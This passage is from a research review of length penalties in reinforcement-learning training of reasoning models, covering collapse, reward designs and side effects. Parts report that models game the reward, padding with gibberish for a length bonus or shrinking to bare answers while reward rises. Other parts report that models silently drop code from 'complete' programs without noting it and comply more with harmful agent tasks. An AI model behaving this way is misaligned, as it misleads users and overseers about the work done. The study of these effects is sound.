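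The paper's reward table conflicts with its analysis. For wrong answers, the table gives the length term as −0.01 × (1 − length/8,192), which penalizes short answers most and so favors long ones. The analysis assumes a penalty that grows with length. If the training software used the printed formula, the term was pushing wrong answers to become longer in runs whose output shrank, so the cause must be something else. If the formula is a misprint, this objection to the paper's explanation does not apply.

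The other flaw is in the proof, which considers two wrong answers of different lengths. Lee and colleagues write that the advantage goes to infinity as the lengths approach each other, but their own formula gives +1 and −1 for any difference in length. With 16 attempts, no advantage can exceed the square root of 15, or about 3.9. The advantage therefore stays bounded, but it doesn't shrink when the differences in length become trivial.

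They also found that about 200 steps before accuracy fell, more than half of the groups in collapsing runs had no spread in their scores, compared with under 35% in stable runs. That may be a useful warning sign for developers, but it fits poorly with the idea of violent pushes, because a group with no spread produces no push.

The cancellation follows from arithmetic. Training did not collapse in a 2026 study of the side effects of length penalties, which did not divide by the spread. Showing that the division caused these particular failures would take several runs of each reward with and without it, but Lee and colleagues left GRPO's formula unchanged throughout.

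Even the run that did not collapse lost more ability than its MATH-500 score suggests. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder test, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, almost as low as the 32.5% scored by a run that had collapsed to 561 tokens on MATH-500. By contrast, after 1,000 steps of GRPO without any reward for brevity, the model still scored 88.8% on MATH-500 while using 26% fewer tokens, and it scored slightly higher than the original model on OlympiadBench.

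### Collapse when only right answers lose points

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, saw a much faster collapse in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They used the same kind of reward as Arora and Zanette but trained with GRPO. Long correct answers earned up to 20% less reward, and wrong answers earned none. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end, the model's token use on AIME 2024 had dropped from 15,326 to 2,037, and its accuracy from 74.1% to 32.1%.

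The damage barely showed on easy tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, output fell from 2,370 tokens to 250, but accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.6%. A developer who checked only that test would have thought the training had succeeded. The penalty had worked well before the collapse. A version of the model with less training used 55% as many tokens as the original across five tests, with the same average accuracy.

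Dividing by the spread may explain part of the difference from Arora and Zanette, whose models kept most of their accuracy. For the same four right answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and a maximum discount of 20%, their method gives the shortest answer an advantage of about +0.08. Without the discount, it gives a right answer in an evenly split group +0.67, so correctness counts far more than brevity. In the same two cases, GRPO gives +1.32 for being the shortest and +1 for being right. The two experiments used different models and training problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

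Unanimous groups probably don't fully explain this collapse. Dai and colleagues chose problems that the model had solved between two and six times out of eight. Even at a success rate of 75%, all 16 attempts would be right only 1% of the time, so most groups must have been mixed at the start. They attribute the collapse to applying the penalty to every problem, including those the model could not yet solve reliably. Shortening would then damage reasoning that the model still needed, and once all attempts at a hard problem fail, this reward gives no signal that could restore it.

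A small experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) supports the idea that timing matters. Its models learned to multiply a list of numbers, first by imitating examples and then through RL with a length penalty. When RL began late in the imitation phase, the model learned to give accurate, short answers, but when RL began earlier with the same penalty, training failed.

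Wang and colleagues report the most extreme shortening. They trained Llama-3.1-8B using GRPO and a reward whose length term follows a cosine curve, and its answers shrank to an average of nine tokens. Its accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, it scored 25.8%, about the same as random guessing. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the same kind of reward, printed only the answer when asked to solve a simple inequality. Its total reward kept rising as its output shrank, so the training curve didn't show the problem.

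Training Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with Kimi's relative length term reduced average output on MATH-500 from 536 tokens to 302 and accuracy from 78.2% to 66.4%. This is weak evidence against Moonshot's own recipe for Kimi, because that recipe doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, and applies the length penalty only after an initial phase of training.

### When reasoning shrinks without a length penalty

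Outputs can also collapse without an explicit length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model on four problems it could not solve. Every attempt scored 0, so every advantage was 0. The only remaining training signal was a penalty for drifting from the model's original behavior. The model was soon writing fewer than 80 tokens per answer. The drift penalty probably acted as an unintended length penalty, because a shorter answer has fewer tokens on which the model can drift.

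Reasoning can also disappear because it adds too little reward. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models on yes-or-no judgments from Netflix, such as whether a user's request was sensitive, using human opinions as the correct answers. They rewarded only the final label. After about 70 steps of GRPO, the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suddenly got much shorter. Their explanation is that guessing the label earned at least as much reward as reasoning about it. If so, the break-even penalty was zero or lower, which is why the reasoning shortened even without a length penalty.

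The length fell from about 300 tokens to 170 on the sensitivity task, although the paper describes it as collapsing toward zero. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases, also fell, from 0.805 to 0.749. Before training, the model had scored 0.748 when told to answer without reasoning, so it lost almost all the benefit of reasoning. One possible reason is that training rewarded every correct label equally. If one label was much more common, guessing it could keep the reward high while the F1 score fell.

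Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the spread, did little better, at 0.758. This would be expected if the problem were the value of reasoning rather than the scaling of a penalty. The effect also depended on the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on all four tasks under GRPO, including from 0.724 to 0.765 on the sensitivity task.

Dong and colleagues then rewarded Qwen for longer reasoning. A simple bonus for length made it produce gibberish up to the maximum of 8,192 tokens, and F1 fell to 0.210. Penalizing answers that fell short of a target length led to coherent filler followed by a guess, with an F1 of 0.760. But a length bonus that applied only to correct answers and stopped at the target raised F1 to 0.851, with about 980 tokens of reasoning. On a second task, where reasoning had not helped before training, the same rule raised F1 from 0.539 to 0.572.

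## Reward designs that shorten reasoning without the collapse

The reward that worked best on Netflix's judgments changed the score only for correct answers. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) also applied their length penalty only to correct answers, and added two more restrictions. When they used Kimi's relative length term from the first step of training, answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable, so they looked for a way to delay the length penalty.

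### Penalties that wait

The Short-RL method keeps Kimi's formula but applies it only when three conditions hold. The answer must be correct. It must be longer than the shortest correct answer to the same problem by more than a set allowance (200 tokens in the logic experiments). The model's accuracy on the current batch of problems must also be within a set margin (5 percentage points in those experiments) of its best so far.

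Under Kimi's term, trivial differences in length can change the score a lot. The allowance prevents this among the shortest right answers. The accuracy condition keeps the penalty off for much of early training, while the model is still learning the task, and switches it off again if shortening starts to lower accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles and also added the penalty to three published recipes for mathematics training. The table gives accuracy and answer length at the end of training. For the middle column, they trained the model without a penalty and then trained it further with Kimi's term.

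| Training setup | No length penalty | Kimi's term in a later stage | Short-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 82%, 763 | 93%, 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 | 46.8%, 1,678 | 48.0%, 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 840 | 43.3%, 621 | 42.9%, 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 | 42.8%, 601 | 43.9%, 620 |

Short-RL did much better than the later stage on the puzzles. On mathematics, the later stage shortened answers slightly more, and with Open-Reasoner-Zero it was also slightly more accurate. Short-RL's clearer advantage on mathematics is that it uses fewer tokens during training. Its attempts were 11 to 33% shorter on average over the whole run, while a later stage can't reduce the tokens the model has already generated. Much of the benefit seems to come from waiting until the model has learned the task. The allowance still matters, because setting it to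 zero produced the shortest answers on the puzzles but reduced accuracy.

### Sparing the problems a model still gets wrong

Short-RL switches the length penalty on or off for a whole batch, while GRPO-λ, which Dai and colleagues designed after seeing Qwen3-8B collapse, does so for each problem. The model attempts each of 128 problems 16 times, and the software ranks the problems by the share of correct attempts. Only the top fifth get the reward that favors short answers. On the rest, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, regardless of length.

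GRPO-λ, trained for as many steps as the collapsed model, still scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, about the same as the original model, while using 43% fewer tokens. Across five tests, it used 47% fewer tokens than the original model, and average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.4%.

GRPO-λ ranks the problems and applies the length penalty to a fifth of them, even if accuracy is falling on all of them. It protects against collapse by rewarding only correctness on the other four-fifths. Limiting the number of penalized problems may be more reliable than lowering the penalty's weight, because GRPO cancels the weight when every attempt at a problem is right. The published training curves end at about 100 steps, so a later collapse is still possible.

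The adaptive length penalty, or ALP, varies the strength of the penalty instead. It multiplies the penalty per token by the share of attempts at a problem that were correct, and counts one attempt as correct if none were. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is therefore 16 times higher for a problem the model always solves than for one it solves once or never. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several strengths of ALP in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). The best version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens. Without a length penalty, the model scored 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens.

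When developers combine ALP with GRPO, GRPO cancels ALP's multiplier whenever the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong. Unless the software discards these groups of attempts, training pushes the model toward short answers as strongly on problems it never solves as on problems it always solves.

*HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) compares the length of each answer with a stored record, the length of the model's shortest right answer so far to the same training problem. A right answer gets a bonus if it is shorter than the record and loses up to 0.7 points if it is longer. A wrong answer loses points for length only if it exceeds the record, so a failed attempt at a shorter solution gets no extra penalty. Using this record avoids a weakness of comparing attempts within a group, which rewards the shortest of 16 even when all 16 are far too long.

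HAPO shortened the answers of three 1.5-billion-parameter models by 33 to 59% across three mathematics tests, while accuracy fell by 2 to 5%. But it compares each answer's length with the shortest correct answer so far to the same problem, so one lucky guess can set an unreasonable standard. Suppose a model first solves a problem in 500 tokens and later guesses the answer correctly in 100. From then on, a careful 500-token solution earns 0.3 points instead of 1. Huang and colleagues note that the software could track the mean or median length instead.

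### Comparing right answers only with each other

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Dense, Not Long* that a single score for correctness and length can also distort the comparison between attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, each of those four is 4,000 tokens long, and right answers lose 0.0001 points per token. Each right answer loses 0.4 points, but wrong answers score 0 with no length penalty, so the average penalty across the group is only 0.1, the same as for a right answer of 1,000 tokens. The advantage of a right answer, before any division by the spread, therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.45, even though no right answer is longer than another.

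The method calculates one advantage by comparing correctness across all attempts at a problem, and another by comparing length among only the correct attempts. It multiplies the length advantage by a fixed weight and by the share of attempts that were correct, then subtracts the result from the correctness advantage. Correctness therefore dominates on hard problems, where few attempts are correct.

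With this reward design, DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, used 60% fewer tokens on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with the same accuracy, 86.9%. On AIME 2025 it used 26% fewer, and accuracy fell from 31.1% to 29.8%. An ordinary length penalty with GRPO lowered accuracy more, especially on GSM8K, the easier test, where answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy fell to 77.2%. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern, keeping its accuracy on GSM8K but failing at AIME, so developers need to check both easy and hard tests.

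Scaling the penalty by the success rate seems to matter. When Peng and colleagues trained a model from DeepSeek's R1 family without this scaling, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 21.9% instead of 26.5%, although that test has only 30 problems.

The case for separating the signals is weaker. A combined score that penalizes right answers too heavily should make them too short, but in the experiment the combined version produced longer answers on MATH-500 than the separated one (3,973 tokens against 3,248), with about the same accuracy. GRPO's division by the spread would also undo the distortion in the example, because all the right answers have the same score and only the size of that score has changed. The argument applies better to methods that skip the division, including the one Peng and colleagues used.

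### Keeping the cut-off and repairing the training

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia kept one of the bluntest length penalties, a score of 0 for any answer over 4,000 tokens, and changed the training around it. They attribute the usual loss of accuracy to how GRPO handles these scores.

Cutting off many answers makes the scores within a group noisy, so their spread is unreliable to divide by. DLER still subtracts each group's mean but divides by the spread across the whole batch of 512 problems. In a direct comparison on a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with GRPO's division. With the batch-wide division, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up around 3% higher at a similar length. Only the division changed in this comparison, a control that the collapse experiments lacked. But the comparison used a cut-off rather than a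 penalty on every token, and GRPO's accuracy declined without collapsing.

DLER also raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase before the training algorithm ignores that token. Such limits keep each update small and affect only about 1% of tokens, but many of these are words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The higher limit lets the model keep learning from them.

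The recipe then discards problems on which every attempt gets the same score. Early in training, the model never reached a right answer within 4,000 tokens on nearly half the problems. Later, it solved about 40% of the problems on every attempt. Without this filter, the model's answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half of its allowance. With it, answers first shrank, then grew again as harder problems entered the training.

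Across five mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from an average of 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 77% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. Hou and colleagues got a much worse result from a cut-off on a similar model, which lost some accuracy and still wrote more than 7,000 tokens on AIME 2024.

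The researchers also combined their recipe with other length penalties. These could trade some accuracy for brevity, or the reverse, but none beat the plain cut-off on both. The cut-off also reduces the computation needed for training, because the software stops each attempt at the limit. Halving the limit for problems that the model solves more than half the time shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by another 10%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

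The recipe made a stronger model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, less accurate. Its answers were less than half as long after training, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to public training problems that were too easy for the model. To repair it, they kept only the largest quarter of the changes to the model's weights, reduced those to 70% of their size and added them to the original model. This restored accuracy to 66.7% while keeping answers 46% shorter than before training. The repair doesn't require access to the original training data.

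### Setting a floor under accuracy

With a fixed weight on length, the developer sets the price of a token and then finds out how much accuracy survives. The constrained form works the other way round. The developer sets the lowest acceptable accuracy, and training searches for a price that keeps the model above it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, write the problem as minimizing length while accuracy stays at or above a floor, C. They then turn it into a single quantity for training to reduce:

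length + λ × (C − accuracy)

The multiplier, λ, rises while accuracy is below the floor, so lost accuracy is penalized more heavily relative to tokens. It falls toward zero while accuracy is above the floor, so training mainly shortens the reasoning.

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, attach the adjustable number to length instead, so it moves in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight + η × (accuracy − floor)

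The weight can't go below zero, and η sets how fast it changes. In the earlier checking example, the best policy under a fixed penalty was to check either every answer, which gave 95% accuracy, or none, which gave 90%. With an accuracy floor of 93%, the weight should fluctuate around the break-even penalty, and the model would check about three-fifths of its answers on average.

Su and Cardie trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with an accuracy floor of 62%, roughly what it scored on the training problems before shortening. Accuracy and length both leveled off with the adjustable weight, whereas both fell sharply after about 100 steps under a length penalty of the same form with a fixed weight. On mathematics tests, the final model used less than half as many tokens as the original and lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy.

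The penalty weight has to adjust quickly enough to prevent a collapse. Su and Cardie started it at 0.001. If accuracy is 10 points below the floor, removing the penalty takes 10 steps with η at 0.001, but 100 steps with η at 0.0001. At the slower setting, the model collapsed before the penalty eased. GRPO may have made the delay worse, because when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, lowering the weight doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief until the weight reaches zero. In the successful run, the weight reached zero at around step 100 of 420 and stayed near zero.

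Lee and colleagues use a similar feedback rule in ACOER, a brevity bonus for right answers that they proposed after their own runs collapsed. The bonus depends on a length budget set 15% below the recent average length of right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight of the bonus grows 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks 5% at a time if accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more over the last 100 training steps.

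ACOER cut Qwen3-1.7B's output on MATH-500 by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, while accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. It cut tokens by 79% on the easiest problems and by 53% on the hardest, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. That loss may be noise, because accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1% on MATH-Hard, a larger set of 1,324 difficult problems.

The feedback rule can miss a slow decline because it compares accuracy with its recent level rather than a fixed floor. A loss of 1.9 points every 100 steps would never trigger it, but would add up to 19 points over 1,000 steps. The moving budget doesn't prevent this, because it keeps pushing answers below the current average length until it reaches 512 tokens. The bonus formula as printed is also undefined for answers longer than 1.2 times the budget (about 2% above the recent average), so working software has to cap it somehow.

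Lee and colleagues report a single run of ACOER, which did not collapse. A simpler reward that gave correct answers a fixed bonus for brevity also avoided collapse in one of two runs, so one success is weak evidence that ACOER's extra controls prevent it.

Gao and colleagues found a continuously adjusted multiplier impractical for language models and replaced it with a rule applied to each problem separately. If at least 80% of the model's previous attempts at a problem were right, its token limit drops by the gap between the longest right answer and the median one. Otherwise, the limit returns to its maximum of 16,000 tokens. Because the accuracy floor applies to each problem rather than to the average, success on easy problems can't make up for failure on hard ones. A small R1 model trained this way wrote 65% fewer tokens across five tests, and its accuracy rose by 15%.

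Part of a gain like that can come from the extra training rather than from shorter reasoning. On the same base model, Peng and colleagues raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.1% using RL with no length penalty. Adding their length signal raised it only slightly more, to 68.5%, and cut token use by a further 19%.

Constraints still need tuning. *Position* (2025), which argues for using them in deep learning generally, tests them on a small classification task. Fixed weights either missed the target or overshot it and reduced accuracy, while a self-adjusting multiplier reached the target across a wide range of adjustment speeds. Training a reasoning model seems to need more careful tuning. *Leash* (2025) used an adjustable multiplier on models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters and reports about 60% fewer tokens with accuracy intact. But *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*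 (2026) found that a badly tuned multiplier made training swing back and forth or shorten answers too cautiously. It therefore drops the multiplier and alternates between shortening answers and restoring accuracy to the original model's level.

### Why the best length depends on how people use the answers

A reward with an accuracy floor minimizes length, but some lengths produce better accuracy than others even when there is no need to save tokens. In a study that appears in the ICML 2026 conference program, Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three small models with different length controls. On most of the mathematics and coding tests, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. The decline remained when the models had more room to finish their answers.

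The researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. This answer kept getting more accurate as reasoning grew longer, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped improving. But longer reasoning also made more of the individual answers differ from the most common one.

Two invented problems show how both can happen. With short reasoning, a model gets problem A right 90% of the time. It gets problem B right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 55%, and its most common answer is right on only one of the two problems. With long reasoning, it gets A right 60% of the time and B right 40%, and its wrong answers are all different. Its average accuracy falls to 50%, but its most common answer is right on both problems.

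The shorter reasoning works better for someone who asks once and uses the reply, but the longer reasoning works better for someone who can ask 64 times and take the most common answer. Asking the short-reasoning model more often would not help with problem B, because the most common answer would still be the same wrong one. A length penalty can therefore raise a model's ordinary test score while lowering the score it can reach with voting.

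The best reasoning length also varies. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, two of the three models kept improving up to the greatest length tried, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. *When More Is Less* likewise found that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. A single target length is therefore likely to be too short for the hardest problems, and the right target changes as training improves the model.

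*SmartThinker* (2026) uses the model's current attempts to estimate the length at which it is most accurate on each problem. The reward favors shortening correct answers only when they exceed that length. The method also adjusts the weight of the length reward so that a correct answer never gets a negative advantage, which can happen to the longest correct answers under GRPO.

### What accuracy does not measure

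Almost all of these results come from models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. The remedies depend on software being able to check whether an answer is right, as it can in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues point out that creative writing and dialogue may have no correct answer to guide the shortening, and that unreliable scoring could apply the length pressure to wrong answers. Moonshot's use of alternating token budgets for K2.5 suggests that easing the pressure from time to time also works in a much larger model, but this evidence comes from one company's training recipe, not a comparison of rewards.

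Even perfect scoring measures only whether the final answer is right, so a lucky guess earns the same 1 point as a verified solution. A floor fixed at the model's original accuracy also doesn't protect later gains. If training raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, the model can then shorten its answers, including by dropping checks, and lose those 5 percentage points without falling below the floor.

In DLER's answers on AIME 2024, the average number of words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" fell from 207 to 51, and from 85 to 28 among correct answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues interpret this as less overthinking, which is reasonable for contest problems on which accuracy held up. The drop is weaker evidence about work where a second look prevents rare but serious mistakes, because such mistakes barely affect an average score. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a length signal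 might still lead their own model to skip necessary verification on extremely hard problems.

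## Which checks and which work shortened models leave out

When a length penalty shortens answers without lowering accuracy, the model has left out text that did not improve its test scores. Arora and Zanette counted how often their model backtracked, meaning it gave up one line of reasoning to try another. On MATH-500, the average fell from 19.14 times per answer before training to 6.39 after.

Shorter text lowers such a count even if the rate per token stays the same. A model that backtracks once every 200 tokens does so 20 times in 4,000 tokens and 10 times in 2,000. The strongest penalty Arora and Zanette tried shortened MATH-500 answers from 4,044 tokens to 1,719 in their 7-billion-parameter model and from 5,310 to 1,716 in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. At an unchanged rate per token, the count of 19.14 would have fallen to about 8.1 in the larger model and 6.2 in the smaller one,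 so shorter text could explain most or all of the drop.

A 2026 experiment on the side effects of length penalties measured backtracking by counting how often the word "wait" appeared per token. This rate fell during training on mathematics. Among correct answers to the same problem, the longest used "wait" at a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short answers also rewarded less backtracking. The drop did not clearly carry over to other material. When models followed a hint planted in a multiple-choice question, the penalized model backtracked about as often per token as one trained without a penalty.

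*Leash* reports a similar count. The frequency of phrases such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell from 9.38 to 3.62 as answers shrank, then rose to 3.69. The paper interprets the rise as the model keeping the reflection it needs. A rise of 0.07 is too small to support this interpretation, and a count of phrases can't show whether a recheck would have caught a mistake.

### What one small model stopped doing

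The side-effects experiment also looked directly at the work that shortened models leave out. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, which gives correct answers less credit when they are long. In most of the tests below, length could reduce the reward for a correct answer by at most 40%, and training lasted 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not fall noticeably, though the researchers measured it with only one attempt per problem.

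The researchers then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts. After training, it answered correctly in 84 of 100. In about half of the 16 failures, it had gone through the text by paragraph instead and reported no errors. That leaves about 8 other failures, close to the 6 before training.

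The model chose between the two methods at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording. By the earlier break-even calculation, reading word by word was well worth the extra tokens, since reading by paragraph missed the error. But the training problems were all mathematics, so training included no reward for good proofreading to offset the penalty. The preference for a shorter route seems to have carried over from mathematics to proofreading. Telling the model to think step by step was enough to make it go back to reading every word.

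This evidence is modest because it involves one text and one misspelling, and the difference is about 2.3 standard errors. The researchers also compared the penalized model with the original rather than with a model that had the same training without a penalty, so RL itself may have caused part of the drop.

The second test did include that control. The models had to turn a method from a class (a bundle of related code) into a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the complete program. The most compressed model, which had trained for another 60 steps with a maximum discount of 60%, had a sharply lower success rate on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but it often stopped where the old method had been and left out every method after it.

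In both tasks, none of the dropped methods needed editing. The researchers therefore reordered the code so that a later method called the extracted function, and performance recovered fully. The model had been leaving out text it would only have copied, while still making the edits that mattered. A second model read its reasoning and found no mention of the omission.

This omission does no harm if the programmer reads the new function and makes the change by hand, but a programmer who asked for the whole program and pastes the output over the old file will delete working methods. One likely reason is that the penalty counted the answer's tokens along with the reasoning. In mathematics the final answer is short, so nearly all the savings come from reasoning, but in refactoring the answer is most of the output. A penalty on reasoning alone would not directly reward shorter code.

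The researchers also tried 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception on three models. Training with a penalty raised the share of terse refusals by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in a 7-billion-parameter R1 model and 3 in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, compared with training without one. Refusals with an explanation became less common, while the share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly and in no consistent direction.

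In ordinary conversation, the penalized model and the control had very similar results when a judge model checked their answers to 100 real user requests for confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. A sample of 100 can rule out a large decline, but it can miss a rare fault. A problem that affects one conversation in a hundred has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

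The researchers concluded that their shortened models took more shortcuts but had no critically bad side effects, and that, by their measure, these models were more open about relying on a hint. These conclusions fit their results, but don't cover larger models or stronger compression. The researchers note that all their models were small and that they couldn't reduce output below about 15% of its original length without the models losing ability.

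### Penalizing only what follows the right answer

A penalty on total length treats a useful step and a useless one alike. *APR* (2026) makes this criticism even of methods that adjust the penalty to a problem's difficulty, because they still don't identify which segments are redundant. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, from researchers at Amazon and Universitat Pompeu Fabra, offers one way to find them. The training software searches the reasoning for the first place where the correct answer appears, and penalizes only what comes after it:

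score = correctness − (tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens)

The penalty applies only if the final answer is right. An attempt that reaches the right answer after 4,000 tokens and continues to 6,000 loses a third of a point, but one that reaches a wrong answer at 4,000 and corrects it at 6,000 loses nothing. The reward therefore discourages the model from confirming an answer it already had right, without penalizing self-correction.

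The software has the answer key but the model doesn't, so the model can only estimate whether its answer is right when it decides whether to check. Suppose it reaches an answer in 2,000 tokens, and a check takes another 1,000 and corrects half of all errors. If the answer is right with probability p, checking loses a third of a point with probability p and gains a full point with probability (1 − p)/2. The expected loss and gain are equal at p = 0.6. A model that maximized this score would therefore check only answers it estimated were less than 60% likely to be right, which is a much stricter limit on checking than most users would choose.

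Training lasted only 50 steps and did not push the models that far. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on examples of concise reasoning, using either its shortest correct attempts or attempts with the closing summary removed, and then applied the reward. With the summary-free examples, Qwen3-8B wrote 29% fewer tokens on average across seven tests, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B wrote 40% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. Training used only mathematics, but answers also became shorter in science, coding and general question answering. On the coding test, both versions of Qwen3-8B lost a little accuracy, while their answers became only about a tenth shorter.

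On one contest problem, the original Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer, 116, and then verified it seven more times. The version trained first on its shortest correct attempts verified it twice, and the version trained without summaries didn't verify it at all. The researchers distinguish between repeating a method, which tends to reproduce the same mistake, and trying a different one, which gives partly independent evidence. The original model's sixth verification looked for a different method. The researchers observed that trained models make fewer checks of this kind too, and acknowledge that this may affect performance.

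Like the rewards in the previous section, this one works only on tasks with a correct answer that software can recognize.

### Refusals and invented answers

Accuracy tests also miss changes in how a model handles requests it should refuse and questions it can't answer. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared shortened models with their originals on 400 harmful requests, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and questions whose accompanying text does not contain the answer. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-8B. The last row shows their own method, which trains on pairs of responses in which the better one is also shorter.

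| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| Trained to hit exact lengths (L1) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| Told "Be concise." | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Trained on short, better responses | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% |

The L1 version became less safe but slightly better at recognizing unanswerable questions. A smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR, stayed about as safe after L1 training, but the share of unanswerable questions it recognized fell from 51.0% to 34.6%, and its responses to them shrank from 1,125 tokens to 395.

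Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models may no longer have had room to think about harm or missing information. Another possible explanation is that any further training can overwrite safety habits stored in the same weights. Some of the team's results count against the first explanation. When told to be concise, Qwen3-8B gave longer responses to harmful requests (880 tokens, up from 682), but fewer of them were safe. A small R1 model trained with another method, Thinkless, also gave longer responses to unanswerable questions but recognized far fewer of them as unanswerable. When the researchers applied their own method to an 8-billion-parameter R1 model, its responses to harmful requests shrank from 1,378 tokens to 376, while the share that were safe rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

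This comparison lacks a model with the same training but no pressure on length, which researchers would need to separate the two explanations. The side-effects experiment included such a model and showed little change in overall compliance. But it used different requests and a different reward, so it doesn't establish why L1 made Qwen3-8B less safe.

A response can also be safe because the model tried to comply and failed. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) separated these failures from refusals in models with compressed weights or memory. Refusals rarely increased, and the models looked safer mainly because they had become worse at carrying out the request.

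Other evidence is mixed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained for short reasoning were no more likely than the original models to tell users what they wanted to hear, but often answered less consistently. Zhu and Li surveyed the field in 2025 and found no consensus on whether longer reasoning makes models safer. They also cite work in which deeper reasoning made models overconfident. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will skip checks that it needs. If long reasoning causes some of the overconfidence, shortening the reasoning could improve the model's judgment about when to check.

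### Reasoning that was better left out

Some of the work that shortened models leave out is clearly unnecessary. Arora and Zanette asked their 7-billion-parameter model for the sum of 1 and 1. Before training, it wrote more than a page, using apples, a number line, Python, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms and Roman numerals. The version trained with the strongest penalty identified the two numbers, added them and answered.

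On GSM8K's grade-school word problems, that same version used an average of 106 tokens instead of 1,626, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 82.3%. With the mildest penalty, the model used 943 tokens and its accuracy was the same as before training. Training without any penalty reduced output to 1,346 tokens. Compared with that control, the model with the mildest penalty used about 400 fewer tokens and was roughly one percentage point less accurate.

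Long reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built tasks to look for this effect and found that models did worse on them as they reasoned for longer. But accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high with extended reasoning. The harm therefore depends on the task, and most studies of length penalties use mathematics tests, which are unlikely to reveal it.

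Penalizing long reasoning sometimes improves accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model's accuracy on questions about audio collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning reversed this, and accuracy peaked at 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. A length penalty also improved accuracy and efficiency in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), where Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a story contained a plot hole. The researchers doubted that the same penalty would suit long-form writing.

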